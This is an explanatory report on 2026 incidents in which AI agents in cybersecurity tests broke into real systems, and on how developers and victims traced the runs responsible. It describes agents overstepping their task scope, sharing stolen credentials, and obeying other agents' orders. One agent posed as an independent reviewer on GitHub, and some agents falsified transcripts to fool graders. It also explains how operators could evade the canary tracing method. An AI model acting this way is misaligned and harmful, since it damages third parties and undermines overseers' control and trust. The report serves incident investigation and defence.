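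On June 26, one agent obtained an administrator's token for Artifactory, and another used it to create a persistent user account. A log entry under that account's name would not identify either agent. An investigator would have to find the entry for the account's creation, then the token that authorised it, then the run that obtained the token. An account like this has no approver or stated purpose, and it can remain in use after the run that created it ends. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI has not said how many it traced to a particular run.

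Agents passed credentials to one another as well. In one case, an agent took a Hugging Face production credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. To establish the provenance of that access, an investigator would need records from both companies:

1. Hugging Face's log could show that one of its own credentials had read the rows.
2. The transcript of the run that read them could show that it got the credential from the board.
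3. The board could show which agent had posted the credential.
4. That agent's transcript could show how it got hold of the credential.

Nobody at Hugging Face had granted this access to any of the agents, so there was no approval to find.

Wijk and colleagues traced messages by their content, searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. With their fullest set of data, they could do this for virtually any message on the board. They were unsure at first whether each name used on the board referred to a consistent agent. It usually did, but nothing on the board enforced this. On July 13, one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action.

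Agents then began signing messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys and 429 messages carried signatures. A valid signature showed that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but not which run held that key. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### How far the attribution went

The published findings answer some levels of the question "Which agent?" much better than others.

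| Level | Finding | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI | Nothing significant |
| Model | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | A small share of activity may have come from other models |
| Version | Test configurations with reduced safeguards | Which saved version of the research model each run used |
| Run | About 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack | The exact numbers, and parts of what many runs did |
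| Source of the task | OpenAI set the ExploitGym tasks, and no person ordered the attack | How far agents were following one another's instructions |

Each "agent" in these counts is a single run. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs, so only a small proportion found the board. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent" throughout its summary. Its logs may not have been enough to distinguish hundreds of runs that shared tokens and an outside machine.

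Investigators have attributed some of the decisive acts to individual runs. Wijk and colleagues report that an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face tokens on July 10 and extracted data from a production server the next morning. That afternoon, JAN183411 became the first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's machines, and it later coordinated other agents.

The model percentages show each model's share of the agents, not its share of the harm. The research model was responsible for the main compromise, but a GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated one of the break-ins, and another copied private data into a public dataset. Both models therefore matter to anyone deciding what to repair.

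It is harder to say who set the task. The ExploitGym instructions limited each agent to the specified flaw, and many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. But agents also assigned work to each other, and in a random sample of 30, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. That action involved both the agent's own choice and an instruction it read while working.

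The transcripts also suggested a different main motive from the one first reported. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's first announcement gave the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the program that would score their work, and roughly 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the motives overlap, so the result is better evidence that interest in the scorer was common than of the exact split.

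Hugging Face also had to correct its account of a third party's role. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the correction to July 30. According to the summary that Schneier reproduces, ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in deploying or operating the evaluation. A benchmark's name in a log identifies the test but doesn't show who is running it.

### What METR and Redwood examined

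Much of what is known about individual runs comes from Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It also set the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

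They had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them file fragments, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning. The operator had also built the models, so it could supply everything it had stored, whereas OpenClaw's users get only what a model's provider chooses to return.

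OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196 from runs that interacted with the board. To see how complete the data were, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but they had records of only a little over 90% of it because many transcripts had gaps. This check covers only the board, so a run that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could still be missing.

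Several other gaps affect the tracing of individual runs:

- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- Some agents communicated through other services, which the copy of the board did not cover.
- OpenAI made the copy on July 20, after agents had gained control of the system that held the board. The researchers think it unlikely that agents had altered the entries, but could not rule it out.
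- Many runs, including those of the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. The researchers do not know why.

The largest weakness is how the researchers read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents missed a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The researchers found no deliberate deception, but were not confident that they would have noticed it. The counts of agents are therefore good estimates, but the accounts of what particular agents were thinking deserve more caution.

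Their work does not confirm how the two companies made the connection. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or anything after July 13. The published account of the credential match comes from OpenAI's report and conference talk.

### False entries in genuine transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The falsified parts show a command that did not run or a result that the command did not produce. In one transcript, a command that should have printed one word appears to return a different word, which the agent had planted as a test. The agents were trying to fool the program they thought would check how they had obtained their flags. The researchers saw very little reasoning about deceiving people.

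OpenAI also describes attempts to tamper with the record of tool use, but says that none it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The two reports came out on the same day, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's beforehand, so neither was written in response to the other.

Whether the reports conflict depends on what OpenAI means by "affected". If it means only that the agents never changed its stored logs, the reports agree, because Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to edit stored transcripts but no successes. If it means that the logs contained no false tool results, the reports conflict, unless the graders and monitors read different logs from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the researchers. OpenAI does not say whether they did. The first reading seems more likely, but OpenAI's wording is broader than the evidence supports.

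No check for later editing would detect these false results. To find them, an investigator needs an independent record of what ran, like the ones that Vispute and Kadam proposed comparing with an agent's own account.

The falsified entries do little to weaken the overall attribution. All the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests, and Hugging Face had its own logs of what happened on its systems. The 7% figure may be too low, because the automated search missed at least one known case and subtler falsification would have been harder to find.

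### The June 27 alert

On June 27, two weeks before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

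The responders had begun with attribution, and it had worked. They knew the operator, the evaluation and the server involved, which was enough to stop the right work even if they could not single out a run. OpenAI does not explain the advice, but the attribution itself may have been reassuring, because a network scan looks less alarming when it comes from agents whose task is to attack software.

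The activity continued until it overloaded Artifactory on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. By then, the June responders had identified the message board, and another internal team had seen agents using one in late May, but OpenAI says the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were not apparent to the leaders handling the July incident.

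Stopping the June evaluation might not have prevented the intrusion. The runs that attacked Hugging Face started on July 7 or later, on a rebuilt server with an empty message board. But the research model had been in training while agents had access to an earlier board and to the internet, and OpenAI found that such behaviour had become more serious during training. To prevent the July attack, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the evaluations closed until it knew why agents were behaving this way. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

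On July 19, OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert, without knowing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and created another administrator account. OpenAI does not say how much of the delay was spent identifying the evaluation, but a rule to pause all high-risk evaluations after such an alert would have let it stop the runs without identifying the evaluation first.

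Both cases support the narrower view that responders should identify only as much as they need to stop the harm. In June they had identified enough but did not act. In July they stopped the runs before they had finished the attribution, and they needed the rest of it to tell Hugging Face whose agents had attacked it.

### What OpenAI changed

Several of OpenAI's changes should make it easier to find the right runs, including tools it is building to locate and halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or task. OpenAI's own clean-up showed the need for such tools. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, but they later found another version still running and stopped it on July 29.

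OpenAI is also setting a minimum standard for monitoring identity and access, network activity and administrative changes across its research systems. It now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning during all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had used what it learned from this incident to improve the monitors.

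New response rules address the failure of June 27 more directly. After an alert of the most serious kind, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also defining which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Unauthorised coordination between runs will be one trigger for escalation.

OpenAI also removed Artifactory from this research environment, so agents there can no longer use it to pass credentials to one another. In its published plan, OpenAI does not mention giving each run its own credential, or an identifier that an outside company could use to recognise an OpenAI agent and report it.

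## Searches of past runs, July to October 2026

Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but after OpenAI's announcement on July 21, other developers had to consider whether their agents had entered systems whose owners hadn't noticed. They had no victim's report to start from, so they searched the transcripts of finished runs for signs of harm and then looked for the victims.

Searching past runs reverses the usual order of an investigation. A developer that finds a break-in in its own transcripts normally already knows the operator, the model and the run, which Hugging Face could not work out. It still has to establish whether the system in the transcript was real, who owned it and what the agent did there. It also has to be sure that it searched every run that could have done harm, and Anthropic's first search did not cover all of them.

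### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic began its search on July 23, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it believed its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs. In all six, Claude was trying to retrieve a flag in an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company knowing.

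- Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its domain name matched the name of the fictional target. They took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- One run of Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to enter more of that company's infrastructure.
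- One run of an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In cases like these, the agent's assigned task is a poor guide to who the victim is. The security company had no part in the PyPI exercise, and Claude did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on July 27. The two it reached had not detected the activity, and on July 30 it was still trying to contact the third.

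In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. Those runs had also had internet access. One contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic had previously dated the earliest incidents to April.

In its September 9 assessment, Anthropic attributes the omission to its reliance on an agentic search, in which AI agents did the searching. But the search also began from a belief about which runs could have reached the internet, and Anthropic had just learned that such beliefs could be wrong. The prompts for these tests stated that there was no access, so using them to decide which runs to search would have excluded the runs that mattered. Anthropic doesn't explain how it drew up its list, so it is unclear how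 much of the omission came from wrong information about access and how much from the agents' mistakes.

The next search relied much less on people's beliefs about internet access. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of such access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Many of the transcripts came from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, and Claude then reviewed those.

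| Stage | What Anthropic examined | Why it chose them | Total found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 test runs | It believed Claude could have reached the internet | 3 incidents in 6 runs |
| August | The missed set | It found them while preparing for METR's review | 4 incidents in 7 runs |
| Wider search, reported in September | About 481 million transcripts, with 9.2 million reviewed closely | It cast a deliberately wide net, then looked for signs of access in the text | 4 incidents in 7 runs |

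The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is some reassurance, but four cases are a small test. A search with a 25% chance of missing each incident would still find all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). Anthropic also knew about these incidents before it ran the search.

Transcripts can also mislead a model used to search them. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the incidents, they missed the PyPI case because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The wider search caught that case, but it might have missed any others with equally misleading transcripts.

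### Why the agents acted

Anthropic took a day to identify the first six runs and the models behind them, but much longer to explain the models' behaviour. On July 30 it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. On September 9 it withdrew that explanation. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

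Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said. To get better evidence, it used resampling, in which researchers restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after editing the information it was given, and see whether it acts differently.

| Model | What Anthropic reported in July | What resampling added |
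|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised that the company was real but continued, in two runs reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It suspected that the internet was real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
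| Internal research model | It stopped once it realised that the target was real | It kept attacking in most of the repeated runs, so its decision to stop may have been luck |

The result for the research model is particularly important because Anthropic had cited that model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. The transcript of one run is good evidence that the model stopped in that run, but it can't show how often the model would stop.

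The new explanation also changed what developers needed to fix. Closing the internet connection and correcting the prompt might have been enough if Claude had only been misled about its surroundings. But if it tends to explain away evidence of harm, developers also have to change its training and test for that tendency before release.

In one simulation of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suggests that changes in training explain the improvement. But in its replication of the PyPI case, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government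 body that tests advanced models, disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

Throughout these revisions, Anthropic did not change which runs and models it held responsible for the first three incidents.

### Invented and reused accounts

AISI had its own incident in the week of Anthropic's first search. On July 28, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They traced the data to an agent that had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share software.

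The agent's run was one of 122 in a comparison of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. It had not told the agents to avoid real people and outside services.

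In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several identities to get its code accepted. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram of the case from AISI's technical report. After someone warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it from one GitHub account and used a second to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. A summary of its reasoning shows it planned to delay the second comment so the two would not look coordinated. The project's maintainer still refused the code.

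The agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's actions included using a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public view. That company was almost certainly Anthropic, because AISI attributed all the remaining unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5.

An account name can therefore mislead investigators in two ways. If one agent has several accounts, they may count it as several people and treat its comments as independent. If several agents use one account, they may blame the first agent for what a later one did. This simplified, invented log contains both errors:

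| Action on GitHub | Account in the log | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a code change | Account A | Run 1, Mythos 5 |
| Endorses the change | Account B | Run 1, Mythos 5 |
| Leaves a message for other agents | Account A | Run 2, Mythos 5 |
| Uses a token to check for activity | Account A | Run 3, GPT-5.6 Sol |

An investigator with only the account names would count two actors instead of three. The first two actions would appear to come from different people, although one run performed both. The last would appear to come from whoever proposed the code. If the investigator had traced that proposal to Anthropic's model, they would send the complaint about run 3 to the wrong company.

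Suspending an account has similar limits. Suspending only account B would leave run 1 with account A. Suspending both would lock out all three runs, but an agent that can register two accounts can probably register a third. In the real case, the agent considered adopting a new identity after people challenged its code.

An identity register would not have listed these accounts, because no one at AISI had issued them. Investigators would have to use the transcripts to list each account an agent created, the runs that used it, and the times of use. AISI could do this because it operated all 122 runs. GitHub could see the accounts but not the transcripts. OpenAI learned of its model's involvement from AISI on August 3, six days after the runs had stopped.

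On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also exploited a real website during Irregular's tests. The site's domain matched the name of a fictional target. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names the site, so it is unclear whether both companies' models attacked the same one. If they did, the owner might have mistaken two developers' agents for a single intruder, because both came from the same testing company.

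### Services Australia

OpenAI had also begun to search its past runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. It found one that had broken into a website of Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

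OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent got past the restrictions on a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data.

| Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event | Days after access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
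| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

Reports that date the break-in to June 18 refer to the same event, which happened while it was still June 18 in the United States. Investigators who match logs across countries have to account for time zones.

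About two-thirds of the 83-day delay passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in internally. Services Australia had not detected it, and OpenAI started its review only after the July intrusion into Hugging Face. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so finding this one may have taken time, but the published timeline doesn't include the date OpenAI first noticed it.

For the remaining 29 days, OpenAI knew that one of its agents was responsible. It told NDTV Profit that it had spent the time validating the facts and investigating what information the agent had accessed (*OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government Website, Albanese Says*). It then emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, where the message went unread for about a day and a half. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, criticised both the delay and the choice of a public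 mailbox (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe*, 2026). OpenAI later apologised (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026).

Poor attribution does not explain those 29 days. Anthropic notified the victims three days after identifying the incidents, though it later had to revise its account of why the models had acted. A victim needs to know which system the agent entered, when and how, to fix the weakness and check for damage. OpenAI could have sent that information first and its findings about the data later.

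Credential records would have been little help to either side. OpenAI said in its email that the model had needed no login, because it had found a way to send commands through the public part of the site and have the server run them. The model had read parts of internal files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Services Australia could look for those requests and the test file, but it had no account to trace or permission to revoke, because the access came from a flaw in the website.

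OpenAI's review also had to distinguish the break-in from ordinary use. The agent visited three other Australian government sites during the same research. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said it had used them much as a member of the public might. A list of every site the agent contacted would therefore have included all four, although it accessed only one without authorisation.

### Google, Meta and outside reviews

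Otago Daily Times' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into govt website* reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents, but it does not explain how either company identified the agents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. These reports add to the evidence that the problem extends beyond one developer, but they provide much less information about which records make it possible to find the right run.

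Outsiders can sometimes find an agent's activity without the developer's records. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the day after they published their report that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The company had stayed quiet about it for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

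Having to give transcripts to outside reviewers can also expose gaps in a developer's own search. Anthropic found the set it had missed while preparing to share transcripts with METR. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave METR and Redwood its broader set of transcripts only after they had pointed out gaps in the earlier one.

METR's review of the OpenAI case is public, but its findings on the Anthropic and AISI incidents apparently had not been published by early December. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks and lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI said in August that it was still working out the scope of a review. METR published a report on Anthropic on November 5, but that report concerns AI research and is separate from the hacking investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own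 development?*

METR runs its own tests, so it also had to search its past runs. In an August 31 update, METR (2026) said an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Stopping whole classes of work

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all stopped groups of runs before they knew which ones had done harm.

| Organisation | What it knew when it acted | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
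| OpenAI, July 19 | Unusual activity came from ExploitGym runs | Active ExploitGym runs, starting about five and a half hours after the alert |
| Anthropic, July 23 | Claude might have reached the internet in some tests | All cybersecurity evaluations, on the day the search began |
| AISI, July 28 | One agent had proposed malicious code to a real project | All related evaluations, within an hour of the alert |

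AISI's case is the best evidence for stopping runs before investigating them. Its staff had found one harmful run and could have stopped only that one, but any of the other nine harmful runs that were still active would then have continued, possibly with accounts the first agent had left behind. AISI needed hours and days to sort through all 122 runs, but it didn't need the results to end the activity.

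Stopping early also seems to have done little damage to the investigation. AISI terminated the runs, isolated the machines and then reviewed all the transcripts. An operator whose only record of a run is in the agent's working memory could not review it after terminating the run.

Anthropic's pause is weaker evidence because the harmful runs the company later identified had already finished. The pause protected against further incidents while Anthropic looked for the fault. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and the Hugging Face intrusion that followed shows the risk of ending such a pause too soon.

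These pauses disrupted work. At AISI, 112 of the 122 runs had taken no unsanctioned action, and the institute also cut off internal access to its most capable models. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review on August 31, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and reported significant costs and delays. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

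Better attribution would have prevented only part of this disruption. If AISI had identified all ten runs at once, it could have let the others continue, provided it was confident they would not find the abandoned accounts. But the runs in Irregular's environment shared a misconfiguration, so even a perfect list of the harmful runs would not have made the next run there safe. A reliable record of which environments could reach the internet would have been more useful, because Anthropic could have paused those and left the rest running.

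The three organisations were also stopping their own tests and training. Pausing agents that handle customers' payments would affect people outside the company and could do much more harm. These cases support stopping first when an operator can pause the work without serious harm to others, but they are weaker evidence about services that people depend on.

Before restarting its evaluations, Anthropic added a classifier that acts on individual runs. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. It wants prompts to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of saying there is no connection.

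## Tracing an agent from the victim's side

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI could find harmful runs in their own transcripts because they had launched those runs. The owner of a damaged system usually has only that system's logs, which show the agent's actions, the accounts it used and the addresses it connected from. The model's vendor can link each model call to a customer's account but cannot see what the agent did elsewhere.

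Suppose an agent floods a shop's support desk with false refund claims. The shop can read the claims but doesn't know which company's model wrote them. That company may have the same text in its logs, but the text is mixed in with the work of thousands of other customers, and the company has no reason to look for it.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two records. They first posted *Who Owns This Agent?* in May 2026 and later revised it to take account of the Hugging Face intrusion. Their method works because an agent passes much of what it reads to its model. If someone places a distinctive signal, called a canary, where the agent will read it, the signal should appear in the vendor's log next to an account.

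### From a planted code to an account

In the shop's case, the protocol would work like this:

1. The shop reports the problem to an authority, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider. Vendors accept requests only from authorities they can authenticate.
2. The authority has the support desk reply to the agent with an invented return code, such as RMA-7T4Q19.
3. The authority notes when the agent read the reply. It sends the vendor the code and a short period to search, with some allowance for delays and differences between clocks. If it doesn't know which vendor hosts the model, it asks every vendor that takes part.
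4. The vendor searches the model inputs of all sessions active in that period and lists those that contain the code, with their accounts.
5. The vendor reviews the matches. It can then act against the account itself or give the result to the authority for legal proceedings.

The shop can reply to this agent, but many agents do not accept messages. For those, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. If an agent is working through a company's servers in order, the authority can plant a canary, a file with a unique name, on the next server and record when something opens it. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing.

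The protocol needs no help from the agent or its operator, but it assumes that the vendor logs its model calls, searches them honestly and keeps the request secret from the operator. A match shows that a session read the canary. This is good evidence if the canary appeared in a private exchange with the agent, but weaker if it appeared on a public web page, where other people's agents might read the same text within the same few minutes.

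### Signals that survive rewriting

A code like RMA-7T4Q19 is a lexical canary, which the vendor finds by searching for the exact text. A long random code is very unlikely to appear in another session by chance, but ordinary processing can remove or change it before it reaches the model. Speech recognition may transcribe it wrongly, or an agent may replace old messages with a summary that omits it. An operator who wants to avoid detection can also remove it by having software paraphrase everything the agent reads.

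For such operators, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are properties of the content's meaning, style or structure. In a phone call these could include the caller's mood and habits of speech. Each property is common, so the authority secretly picks a combination from a longer list and works it into what the agent reads. The vendor runs a classifier on each active session and counts how many of the chosen properties it finds.

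In their tests on conversations, the list had 30 writing patterns. If the authority picks 5, there are 142,506 possible combinations. If the vendor requires at least 3 of the 5 for a match, the operator has to remove at least 3 to escape. An operator who knows the list but not the selection might remove a fixed number of patterns, *s*, from everything the agent reads. Chocron and colleagues give a general formula for the chance of escape, which in this case becomes:

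```
P(escape) = [C(s,3)·C(30−s,2) + C(s,4)·C(30−s,1) + C(s,5)] / C(30,5)
```

C(*a*,*b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If removal and detection both work perfectly, the results are:

| Patterns removed, out of 30 | Chance of escape |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 20 | 81% |
| 28 | 100% |

To discourage operators from removing patterns, Chocron and colleagues choose properties that the agent needs for its task, so that stripping them out also makes the agent perform worse.

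### How well the tests worked

Chocron and colleagues tested three settings. They generated about 200,000 conversations with a language model, marked 10,000 real web pages, and had an agent attempt 15 hacking challenges built for the purpose.

When the operator did not filter what the agent read, the search recovered every exact code planted in the conversations and hacking challenges. On web pages, the result depended on the code's position. Codes in the best positions in visible text survived more than 60% of the time, even when a language model extracted the page's content.

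The table gives the results for semantic canaries, with five properties planted each time. "Rephrased" means the operator paraphrased all incoming text. Under targeted rewriting, the operator knew the full list of properties and tried to change every one it found.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found, rephrased | Found, targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
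| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Paraphrasing had little effect on detection except in conversations, where targeted rewriting defeated the method most of the time. Planting nine patterns and requiring four raised the share detected under that attack to 47%. In a test with nine patterns, the rewriting also more than doubled the length of the messages and lost over a quarter of their names and numbers. A scam agent might manage without those details, but an agent trying to break into a server probably needs them.

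An operator could instead ignore anything that contains too many of the listed properties. Chocron and colleagues picked one setting for each kind of material, each with a false-match rate below 2%. At those settings, the operator would have to ignore 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of ordinary web pages and 43% of ordinary hacking sessions.

The detection rates for web pages and hacking challenges may be too high. The marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data, and Chocron and colleagues did not compare examples of equal length. The false-match rate for hacking challenges comes from only 150 unmarked sessions.

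False matches are a bigger problem for practical use. If 100,000 sessions are active during the search period, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 1,500 innocent matches, and a rate of 10.6% would produce about 10,600. A stricter setting for conversations, with nine patterns planted and six needed for a match, had a rate of 0.2%. That would still produce about 200 innocent matches, and the search missed 21% of marked conversations. A vendor's real traffic covers many more subjects than these tests, so its rates could be higher or lower.

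The authority could repeat the process with a new selection and keep only the sessions that matched both times. Two rounds at 1.5% would leave about 23 of the 100,000 if false matches were independent, but the real number is probably higher because a long session that naturally contains many of the properties is likely to match again. A semantic match is therefore a lead for investigators to check, and is weaker evidence than a long random code found in a private exchange, which comes close to identifying the session.

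The exact search looks practical. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 documents, its running time grew in proportion to the number of documents, and searching the vendor's stored tokens was about twice as fast as searching characters. A large vendor has far more traffic, but it would search only the sessions active in the period and could divide the work among many machines. The semantic search needs a classifier to score every active session, and the vendor must keep the necessary data until a request arrives.

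### Which of the 2026 incidents it could have traced

The protocol fits AISI's incident best. An agent was corresponding with real people on GitHub, so someone could have put a code in a reply. AISI was using the models through their developers' interfaces, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, so Anthropic could probably have found AISI's account whatever name the agent invented. The vendor's log would also have been harder to tamper with than the agent's earlier GitHub posts, which it edited to make them look harmless.

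To use the protocol in the Hugging Face intrusion, Hugging Face would have had to plant a canary while the agents were still active and then ask several vendors to search for it. OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts. The protocol as written does not cover a vendor that is also the operator, and it relies on the vendor being honest.

A victim may not need to plant anything, because Chocron and colleagues' definition of a lexical canary includes any long enough text that the agent read and that is unique within the search period. The stolen credentials that OpenAI and Hugging Face both recognised happened to work as a canary. A company that records the unusual file names or error codes it showed an intruder could therefore ask the vendor to search for them after the agent has gone, as long as the vendor still has its logs.

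Services Australia could not have used any of this because it had not noticed the break-in. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed either.

The protocol does not cover agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own machines, because no vendor sees their model calls. Hugging Face had considered such a setup as one possibility when it suspected an open-weight model. The protocol does cover open-weight models that the operator rents from a hosting company.

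Finding an account may not identify the person responsible. A thief may be using the account holder's key. Or the account may belong to a company that built a product on the vendor's model, and that company would then have to search its own records for the customer.

### Single incidents and large numbers

Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigation is good enough for a single incident. Investigators can combine platform records, network logs, payment trails and court orders to trace the operator. But each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents could cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

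Their evidence for this is an analogy with software flaws. Reports of new flaws rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 of them in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew. Attribution could become overloaded in the same way, but the analogy does not show that it has. The agent incidents made public in 2026 were few enough for people to investigate one at a time. The true number is unknown, since developers found several only by searching old transcripts.

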